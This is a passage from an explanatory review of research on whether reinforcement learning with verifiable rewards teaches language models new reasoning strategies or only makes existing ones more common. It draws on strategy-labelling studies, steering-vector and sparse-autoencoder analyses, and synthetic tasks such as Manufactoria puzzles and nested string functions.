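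Lee, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and found that GRPO reduced the number of different approaches the models used. Among 16 correct solutions to a problem, Qwen2.5-3B used 2.30 approaches on average before training and 1.79 after. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. These counts don't show whether any of the approaches are new.

### Fewer strategies, and some that look new

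In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked for both. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then sampled 16 responses per question from both the base model and the RL model, using 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read each response on its own and described the method behind its final conclusion. It then grouped the descriptions for each question, without seeing which model had written the responses or which were correct. It treated solving a problem by algebra and searching through every case as different methods, but ignored differences in notation, arithmetic slips and the choice between working by hand and writing code. A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked the descriptions and the groups, but Cheng and colleagues report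 no comparison with human labels.

The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). The largest drops were on programming questions. One of these asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Eight base responses kept a sorted list and used binary search to find the nearest value, six compared pairs of numbers directly, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 RL responses used binary search.

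Yet 487 of the 3,840 RL responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. One programming task was to find every place where one text pattern occurs within a certain distance of another. All 16 base responses compared the occurrences pair by pair. Five RL responses did the same, but 11 used binary search, which repeatedly halves an ordered list of positions until it finds the right one. If each pattern occurred 10,000 times, comparing every pair could need 100 million comparisons, while binary search would need about 140,000 steps, or 14 for each of 10,000 positions.

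If the two models were equally likely to use binary search on this question, all 11 uses would come from the RL model only about once in 30,000 times. This is strong evidence of a real change, even with 240 questions to pick an example from.

But the base model could already use binary search, since half of its responses to the question about differences used it. RLVR made the model apply the technique to a question where it had rarely or never done so. The 12.7% measures only whether strategies are new for a question, so it can include ones the model already used on other questions.

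### How often would a fresh base response look new?

If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 responses will include it. As with solved problems, the base model could still use a strategy up to about 17% of the time even if it appears in none of the 16.

The 12.7% therefore needs a control, which is the share of fresh base-model responses that use a strategy missing from the original 16. If that share were 12%, the RL figure would be unremarkable, but if it were only 2%, most of the RL figure would reflect a real change. The study's appendix on strategy labelling contains no such control. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the questions while keeping the strategy labels and the 16 base responses fixed.

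Cheng and colleagues could roughly estimate the control rate from the responses they already have by checking whether each base response's strategy appears among the other 15. A response would look new only if no other response used its strategy. In the example with eight, six and two responses, none would look new. With an average of 3.24 strategies per question, at most about 2.24 could typically appear only once, which would make up to 14% of base responses look new. The control rate could thus lie anywhere from zero to slightly above the 12.7%. The top of that range is unlikely, because nearly every question would need one dominant strategy, with each of the others used only once.

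Most of the responses needed for a better control already exist. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per question for five of the six benchmarks, at the same temperature and top-p. Labelling some of the extra base responses would show how many of the 487 remain after a longer search.

Other choices could raise the 12.7%. Each response gets only one label, for the method that produced its conclusion, so a base response that tried binary search and then abandoned it counts as not using it. When some responses have no recognisable method, fewer than 16 are left to search for a match. Cheng and colleagues correct for this when they count strategies per question, but not when they look for missing ones. A strategy also doesn't have to work to be counted, so some of the 487 responses may follow new methods that fail.

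### A theory with a fixed list of strategies

Cheng and colleagues go on to model RLVR mathematically. In their model, a response to question $x$ consists of choosing a strategy $z$ and then producing an answer $y$ with it:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Training on some questions changes the choice of strategy on others. For a new question $x'$, the model's probability of using strategy $z$ after RLVR is proportional to

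$$\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

where the $x_i$ are the training questions and $c_i$ measures how much the model's internal representation of $x'$ overlaps with that of $x_i$.

Suppose RLVR on a single easier counting problem raises the share of responses that use the elimination argument from 1% to 64%, and that this problem's overlap with the tournament problem is 0.5. The argument's factor is then 64^0.5 = 8, and the factor for all other strategies is about 0.6. If the base model used the argument in 1 of every 1,000 responses to the tournament problem, the RL model would use it in 1.3% of them. The chance of seeing it at least once in 256 samples would rise from 23% to 97%.

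The problem would look newly solved, although the base model already had the strategy. If the training problems had favoured adding up the rounds, the elimination argument would have become rarer under the same formula. Cheng and colleagues prove that either effect can be the larger one across a benchmark, so pass@k at large k can rise or fall while the list of strategies stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues state, however, that the fixed list is an assumption. Every strategy on it starts with a probability above zero, and none can be added, so the theory can't show whether RLVR creates strategies. It proves only that coverage can widen without new ones. The coverage proof also assumes that a valid strategy always leads to the right answer.

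*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) uses an earlier two-stage model that instead gives each strategy a fixed success rate. Under a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal reweighting multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(success rate/β). With β at 0.001, a strategy that works 60% of the time gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰ over one that works 50% of the time, so RLVR should end with a single strategy. The later study's 2.66 strategies per question suggest that real training stops well short of that.

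Their experiments support part of the model. They gave language models from before and after RLVR the opening of a response that already followed a certain strategy, and measured how often each finished correctly. In a game where the player adds and subtracts to reach a target number, the success rates barely changed, but the RL model used the most successful strategy far more often. However, they report that success rates stayed the same only "sometimes". On competition mathematics, Qin and colleagues found instead that GRPO improved execution much more than planning.

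### Moving boxes after training on mathematics

The largest gains in coverage came on BoxNet, a set of puzzles in which the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Cheng and colleagues tested 100 of these puzzles with 1,024 samples each. They also trained a second version of the Qwen model on mathematics and code, and trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on the mathematics problems:

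| BoxNet | pass@1, base → RL | pass@1024, base → RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics and code | 3.8% → 11.2% | 34% → 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

More sampling would probably close the gap only slowly. The Qwen base model gained about four puzzles when the number of samples per puzzle rose from 256 to 1,024. If every further fourfold increase added another four, the model would need several hundred thousand samples per puzzle to reach 51.

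On one puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of its 1,024 attempts before RLVR and in 749 afterwards, so its success rate rose from probably below 0.3% to 73%. Cheng and colleagues compared a pair of responses to this puzzle. The base model's plan delivered only the red box, while the RL model's plan delivered all three boxes and made the intermediate stop that the puzzle required for the blue one. Both plans were in the correct format, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. This puzzle is exceptional, since Gemma's 13 other newly solved puzzles averaged only about 20 successes each.

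Neither model trained on BoxNet, so no successful BoxNet plan could have earned a reward. The gain must have come from training on other questions, as in the two-stage theory. But Cheng and colleagues didn't sort the BoxNet responses by strategy, so it is unclear what transferred. The RL model may have planned differently, or used the same kind of plan but kept track of every instruction. Judged by 1,024 samples, the solutions to at least 17 puzzles were unreachable for the Qwen base model and became reachable after RLVR on mathematics.

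RLVR also removed useful strategies. One problem in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, is to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for example by sorting the list first. The version trained on mathematics and code never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another CodeContests problem, successes rose from 0 to 74 after training.

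### Steering the base model from inside

Another approach is to look inside the base model for the ability to reason in a certain way, rather than labeling the strategies in a model's output. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The autoencoder sorted the model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

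For each category, they then fitted a *steering vector* in the base model. This is a fixed direction that pushes the model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. To generate a response, the base model and the reasoning model read the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determines the category, and the base model writes the next token with that category's vector added.

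For the four RL models, from an open project called Open-Reasoner-Zero, the steered base model recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy on average:

| Base model | GSM8K: base, steered, RL | MATH-500: base, steered, RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25%, 43%, 47% | 27%, 36%, 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52%, 68%, 75% | 39%, 55%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72%, 91%, 93% | 64%, 76%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70%, 96%, 97% | 61%, 82%, 96% |

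Steering affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same method recovered 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The controls support the claim that the vectors and their timing both matter. On two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

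The hybrid decoder in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* inserted the RL model's own tokens. Here the RL model supplies only a category and its timing, so the base model contributes more. But the vectors also reflect the RL model, because Venhoff and colleagues fitted them to predict its next tokens. A handful of fixed directions can carry general habits that RLVR taught, though not the solutions to hundreds of problems.

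The 76% figure also depends on easy problems and small models. On MATH-500, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 50% and 60% of the gap, and the study includes no competition problems as hard as AIME. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models is ambiguous, because distillation may have added new kinds of reasoning or the method may have failed to find vectors for them.

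The experiment shows that the base model can carry out steps such as checking when something triggers them, but not how often it would take those steps on its own. The categories are also much broader than strategies, so a vector for setting a subgoal doesn't show whether the model would come up with binary search.

### Thirteen features that seem to appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using a similar tool. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to track Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of GRPO. The scores of thirteen features were near zero in the early checkpoints and rose steadily. The study concludes that RLVR appears to construct the behaviours behind these features "from scratch".

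The design can't support that conclusion. The autoencoder learned its features from the final RL model alone, so it could miss the same behaviour in the base model if the base model represented it in a slightly different direction. The tracking also starts at step 2, so the study didn't measure the thirteen features in the base model.

The score compares a feature's activity on words associated with reasoning, such as "therefore", with its activity on other words, so an active feature can score close to zero if it is equally active on both.

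The four features the study describes in detail respond to the phrase "The final answer is", to headings such as "Identify the condition", to "we can write" before an equation, and to verbs such as "test" and "using". These phrases are common in written solutions and appear many times in the training data of a model with extra mathematical training. The rise in these features is better evidence of a change in the model's writing style than of a new method.

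In the study's other results, more new features didn't mean better reasoning. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that didn't emerge with the other two problem sets. Training on problems it always solved produced five such features, and training on problems it sometimes solved produced four. But average accuracy on five benchmarks was highest after training on the problems it sometimes solved, at 38.1%, compared with 33.6% after the easy problems, 31.9% after the hard ones and 30.9% for the base model.

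A fairer test uses features learned from both models at once, as Du and colleagues did. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained a *sparse crosscoder*, which describes the activity of two or more models with one shared set of features. For each feature, they measured the RL model's share of its weight. A share of 1 means that only the RL model has the feature, 0 that only the base model has it, and 0.5 that both models use it equally. In their Qwen models, most features were close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1.

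Shi and colleagues also picked out a small set of features that were more active in the RL model on problems that it solved and the base model didn't. Switching these off made the RL model much worse, and strengthening them made the base model better, even on types of task that RLVR hadn't covered. This suggests that RLVR mainly reweights existing features, though the few features near 1 may be specific to the RL model. The analysis also covers individual features rather than whole solutions.

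## Tasks the base model almost never solves

RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so it should fail on a task the base model almost never solves. If it succeeds anyway, either the base model could already produce the solution, but too rarely for anyone to notice, or training led the model to a solution the base model would not have reached. Base models solve most AIME and MATH-500 problems within a few hundred samples, so several groups have built their own tasks to look for such cases.

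### No successes in 128 samples

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so models couldn't have seen the solutions in pre-training. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

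The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. It solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. For a single problem, 128 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. But if the result covers the 100 test problems, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its average success rate across them is probably below 1 in 4,000.

GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward, because in nearly every group of 16 responses, no response passed them all. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, still producing almost no complete solutions. One possible reason is that a useless program can earn partial credit. For example, a factory that accepts every tape passes every test where the tape should be accepted.

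Training then continued from a checkpoint of this warm-up, but switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%, and the final model solved all the test problems.

Sun and colleagues call the jump *grokking*, a term for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. They describe it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. But the curve would also look flat and then nearly vertical if the model had occasionally used that strategy from the start of the plateau. Under the simplest RL update, the score of a correct response with probability p rises in proportion to p(1 − p), so learning is very slow while successes are rare. If a model chooses between one correct and one wrong response, going from 0.1% to 1% correct takes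 about seven times as long as going from 1% to 90%.

### Reaching a solution through intermediate models

Each training step used 48 problems with 16 responses each, for a total of 345,600 responses over 450 steps. If the base model wrote a correct program once in a million responses and training left that rate unchanged, there would be a 29% chance of getting at least one correct program in the 450 steps.

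Partial credit can help a model learn tasks that the base model almost never solves. Suppose a correct program needs three features, and each appears independently in 1% of the base model's responses. All three then occur together in one response in a million. But if each feature alone lets a program pass a few more tests, about eight of the 768 responses in every step earn extra credit for it. Once training has raised each feature to 10%, one response in 1,000 has all three, so 345,600 responses contain about 350 complete solutions to reinforce.

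RL samples from the current model at each step, so the base model's success rate limits only the start of training. A million-fold increase over 450 steps averages 3.1% per step. Each update can favour responses that are typical of the model that wrote them, and the final model may still write solutions that nobody would ever get by sampling the base model.

The intermediate models have to lead towards the solution, though. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. After the basic families, one copy of the model trained on matching colour patterns and another on puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number. The two families were about equally difficult, but only the copy trained on pattern matching later mastered HAS. On a harder family, PREPEND, even partial credit never produced a complete solution.

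Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, describe mathematically when a reward for the final answer is enough. In their model, each step of a response chooses one operation from a fixed list. They compare the chance of success after choosing an operation with the chance after not choosing it:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{operation chosen})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{operation not chosen})}$$

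Training makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and a model that gets the first step wrong still reaches the answer by a shortcut 20% of the time. After a correct first step, the model succeeds only if it also gets the second step right. If the base model gets the second step right 10% of the time, ρ = 0.5 and training steers it away from the right method. If it does so 30% of the time, ρ = 1.5 and it learns the right method.

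Barzilai and colleagues prove that if every correct operation has a clear enough advantage, training finds the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Their procedure resamples each question until it gets a correct response, and the number of updates excludes the discarded attempts. For a one-in-a-million solution, those attempts use most of the compute. The theory also fixes the list of operations in advance, so it covers new combinations of existing skills but not new skills.

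That limitation also matters for Manufactoria. Recognising a sequence by tracking how much of it has appeared so far is a standard computer science exercise, and the base model may well have known how to do it in an ordinary programming language. If so, RLVR taught the model to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit in a second task, writing programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After RLVR on simple cases, the model solved 60% to 70% of the unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems with special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly, which call for a different approach.

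### Combining functions learned separately

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that separates individual functions from their combination. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, one removes adjacent repeated letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, these two turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

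Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model answered questions with the definitions in view, and they then fine-tuned it on its correct responses with the definitions removed. The fine-tuned model is the base model for the RLVR stage, which used nested functions and based the reward only on the final string. RLVR trained on some of the functions, and the tests used the rest. A problem's level is the number of functions it nests.

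| Second stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct Level 2 responses | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

RLVR on Level 2 problems therefore helped with deeper nestings than any in training, raising accuracy on Level 4 from 1% to about 15%. Fine-tuning on correct responses to the same problems did not have this effect. One difference is that RLVR also makes wrong responses less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found the same contrast in a small transformer with fully controlled pretraining data. Fine-tuning on correct responses helped early and then stalled, while the RL-trained model went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more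 samples.

In Yuan and colleagues' pass@k curves, the base model catches up with the RL model on Levels 1 and 2 as k grows, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On Level 5, however, the RL model's lead grows from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because their base models could already solve most of the test problems, so RLVR gave them little incentive to learn anything new.

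But the base model may not have been far from the right strategy. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the responses to Level 3 problems. More than half of the base model's responses ignored the nesting and more than 35% misunderstood it, so at most 15% may have handled it properly. After RLVR on Level 2, no response ignored the nesting. About 28% were correct, and another 55% followed the right order but got one function wrong, so about a third of the responses with the right structure were correct.

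If the base model did equally well whenever it handled the nesting correctly, it would need to do so in about 15% of its responses to reach its starting accuracy of 5% on Level 3. This rough estimate agrees with the error counts. If it is right, the base model already applied the functions one after another fairly often, and RLVR raised the share of responses that did so from about 15% to over 80%. The Level 5 result is better evidence that RLVR did more than reweight existing strategies, because extra samples did not close the gap.

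The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In a model that had learned the basics of both tasks, RLVR on strings alone raised the share of three-number Countdown problems solved from 17% to 35%. The same RLVR did not help a model that had never learned the Countdown basics. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on Countdown itself and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, the model solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on and used tree shapes that were new to it. It learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones.

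A defender of the reweighting view can answer that all the parts existed before RLVR. Yuan and colleagues had already taught Llama the single functions, and it had presumably read a lot of computer code with nested function calls. Yuan and colleagues wouldn't dispute that the parts existed, since they define a new skill as a way of combining existing abilities that solves previously unsolvable problems, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the result.

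### Training on single steps only

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR can enable a model to solve long problems without training it on them. The success rates of the steps multiply, so raising each from 30% to 70% in a five-step problem raises the success rate for the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

The experiment used four invented calculation systems. In one, each element is a group of three letters, and two elements are combined by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, nearly all instruction-tuned, were trained for 100 steps of GRPO on single operations and then tested on chains of two to five.

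Wang, Li and colleagues selected the chains of operations that a base model had failed in all 128 samples. After RLVR, the model solved 22.6% of these chains at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on that group was 60%. Accuracy on a chain also correlated with the product of the accuracies on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, RLVR also made some models, mainly Llama and Gemma, worse at some of the single operations they had been good at.

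This is good evidence that improving each step is enough to turn near-certain failure into frequent success, but weak evidence that the base model couldn't solve the chains. At the 0.24% success rate in the paper's own example, all 128 samples would fail 73% of the time, but 1,024 samples would include a correct answer 92% of the time. The models' average reward on single operations also started near zero and rose sharply, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning to put the answer in the required format.

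The result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that RLVR on single functions hardly helped with nested ones. The findings probably differ because models fail at the two tasks for different reasons. In a chain of additions, the plan is obvious and the model only has to avoid mistakes. In the string task, the model often didn't recognise that it had to apply several functions, and training on single functions doesn't reward it for noticing this.

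Other results mostly support Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two skills together. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which started both kinds of RL training from the same model, training on single functions raised accuracy on chains of four by 10 points, to 14.8%, and training on chains of three raised it much more. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills does not reliably improve the combined tasks.

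RLVR may also need the model to have seen some examples of combined skills before RL begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the supervised training before RL included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. If Llama's pretraining data already included nested functions, that would explain the difference.

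*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on strings that pass through four functions in a row. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. A short phase of supervised training on combined functions brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as many tokens in total. As in Manufactoria, RL needed a starting model that already succeeded sometimes.

### Problems gained and lost during ordinary training

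Synthetic tasks let researchers identify exactly which skills a model has learned, but they may not resemble ordinary mathematics, where skills overlap and the base model has seen something similar to most problems. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* instead looked for newly solvable problems on standard benchmarks. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 school competition problems for 20 *epochs* (passes through the data) and sampled 256 responses per test problem at several points during training.

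On three harder benchmarks, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 samples. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but after 20 epochs, at the end of training, it solved only 38. Together, the six checkpoints tested solved 134 of the 265 at least once. Over the 20 epochs, the model also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

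Chance explains many of these gains. A second set of 256 samples from the base model would also solve some of the 265, but the study reports a statistical test instead of a second set. Suppose training didn't change a problem's success rate, and the two sets of 256 samples, one from before training and one from after, contained one correct response between them. That response would fall in the later set half the time. With five correct responses, all five would fall in the later set about 3% of the time. Of the 70 problems gained after two epochs, 43 had exactly one correct response and only three had five or more. A benchmark with hundreds of problems will produce a few such cases by luck.

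The losses are much clearer than the gains. By the end of training, the model had gained three problems that it answered correctly at least five times and lost 32 that the base model had answered correctly at least five times. If training had not changed the success rates, the two numbers should be about equal.

The study attributes the losses to training that continues after it has stopped being useful for pass@256. If the model solves a problem in one of eight training samples, its success rate on that problem is roughly 1 in 8, so 256 samples will almost certainly include a correct one. More training on that problem can only concentrate probability on fewer solutions. To test this explanation, another copy was trained only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and its pass@256 was higher than the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

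Those updates had no correct responses to reinforce. They only lowered the probability of the sampled wrong responses, which leaves more probability for everything else. This is a second way for RLVR to make a rare solution more common, although such updates don't specifically favor the solution. With a method built on the same idea, the number of AIME 2025 problems solved in 256 samples rose from 16 to 19 out of 30. However, the scoring was lenient, because it accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, which gives a model that keeps guessing more chances.

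Liu and colleagues also reported gains of this kind from ProRL, which trains for longer on more varied tasks. Sun and colleagues cite this result as the main evidence for the optimistic view. The reported gains were on puzzles with letters on a two-dimensional grid, which the base model did poorly on. These puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked tasks. Such gains are plausible, because the BoxNet puzzles that Cheng and colleagues tested became solvable after RLVR on mathematics alone.

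NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress slowed after thousands of training steps, then stopped or reversed. Yang retested the later ProRL v2 and found only a handful of problems that its base model seemed unable to solve.

The number of samples affects all these counts. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, an RL-trained image generator produced a correct picture for 20 prompts that its base model had failed in 128 tries. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of them.

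### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define where reweighting ends. They call the behaviours a model can reach within a limited number of samples and limited training its *accessible support*. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is *elicitation*, while training that changes which behaviours are within reach is *creation*. A solution that appears once in several hundred samples is rare but accessible, so making it common is elicitation, however large the gain in accuracy. A solution lies behind a *barrier* if reaching it requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling doesn't reliably complete.

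By this standard, the five-step example of Wang, Li and colleagues is elicitation, and Manufactoria is a good candidate for creation. But the classification depends on the number of samples. All 20 of the image generator's prompts would count as creation at 128 samples, but half would count as elicitation at 1,024. Li and Liu accept this, and say that claims about new capabilities should state the sampling budget and the mechanism.

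Li and Liu also note that ideal reweighting can quickly make a rare correct response common once the penalty for drifting from the base model is weak enough. If a problem's only correct response has a base probability of one in a million, the ideal RL model writes it 2% of the time when the penalty's weight β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05. The difficulty is finding the response in the first place. The string-function, single-step and overtraining experiments didn't include the penalty in their training objective, so it did not hold those models near their bases.

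Li and Liu respond to the claim that RL can create capabilities. They agree that RL can contribute, but credit whatever makes new solutions reachable, such as search, feedback on intermediate steps, or tools. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment fits that description. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits it less well, because they rewarded only correct final strings and got their gains on deep nestings by training on shallow ones. They added a supply of easier problems, and RLVR on those problems produced the intermediate models. Most RLVR runs train on problems of mixed difficulty, so it is hard to distinguish reward alone from reward plus something else.

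These studies base their arguments on success rates, not on how likely the successful responses were under the base model. Scoring those responses would take little compute and could settle some cases. For example, suppose the restricted KL divergence of the final model's correct HAS programs from the base model were 12. The base model would then write a correct program in at least one of every 160,000 or so responses. The 450-step plateau included 345,600 responses, so the solution would have been rare but could have been found by sampling. A divergence of 40 would be inconclusive, because differences in wording alone can produce one that large.

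The probabilities of single tokens would also help. For the string task, they would show how often the base model applies the next function after finishing one. If it usually does, RLVR mainly had to start the response in the right way. If the base model almost always stops there, Yuan and colleagues have a stronger case that it lacked the strategy.
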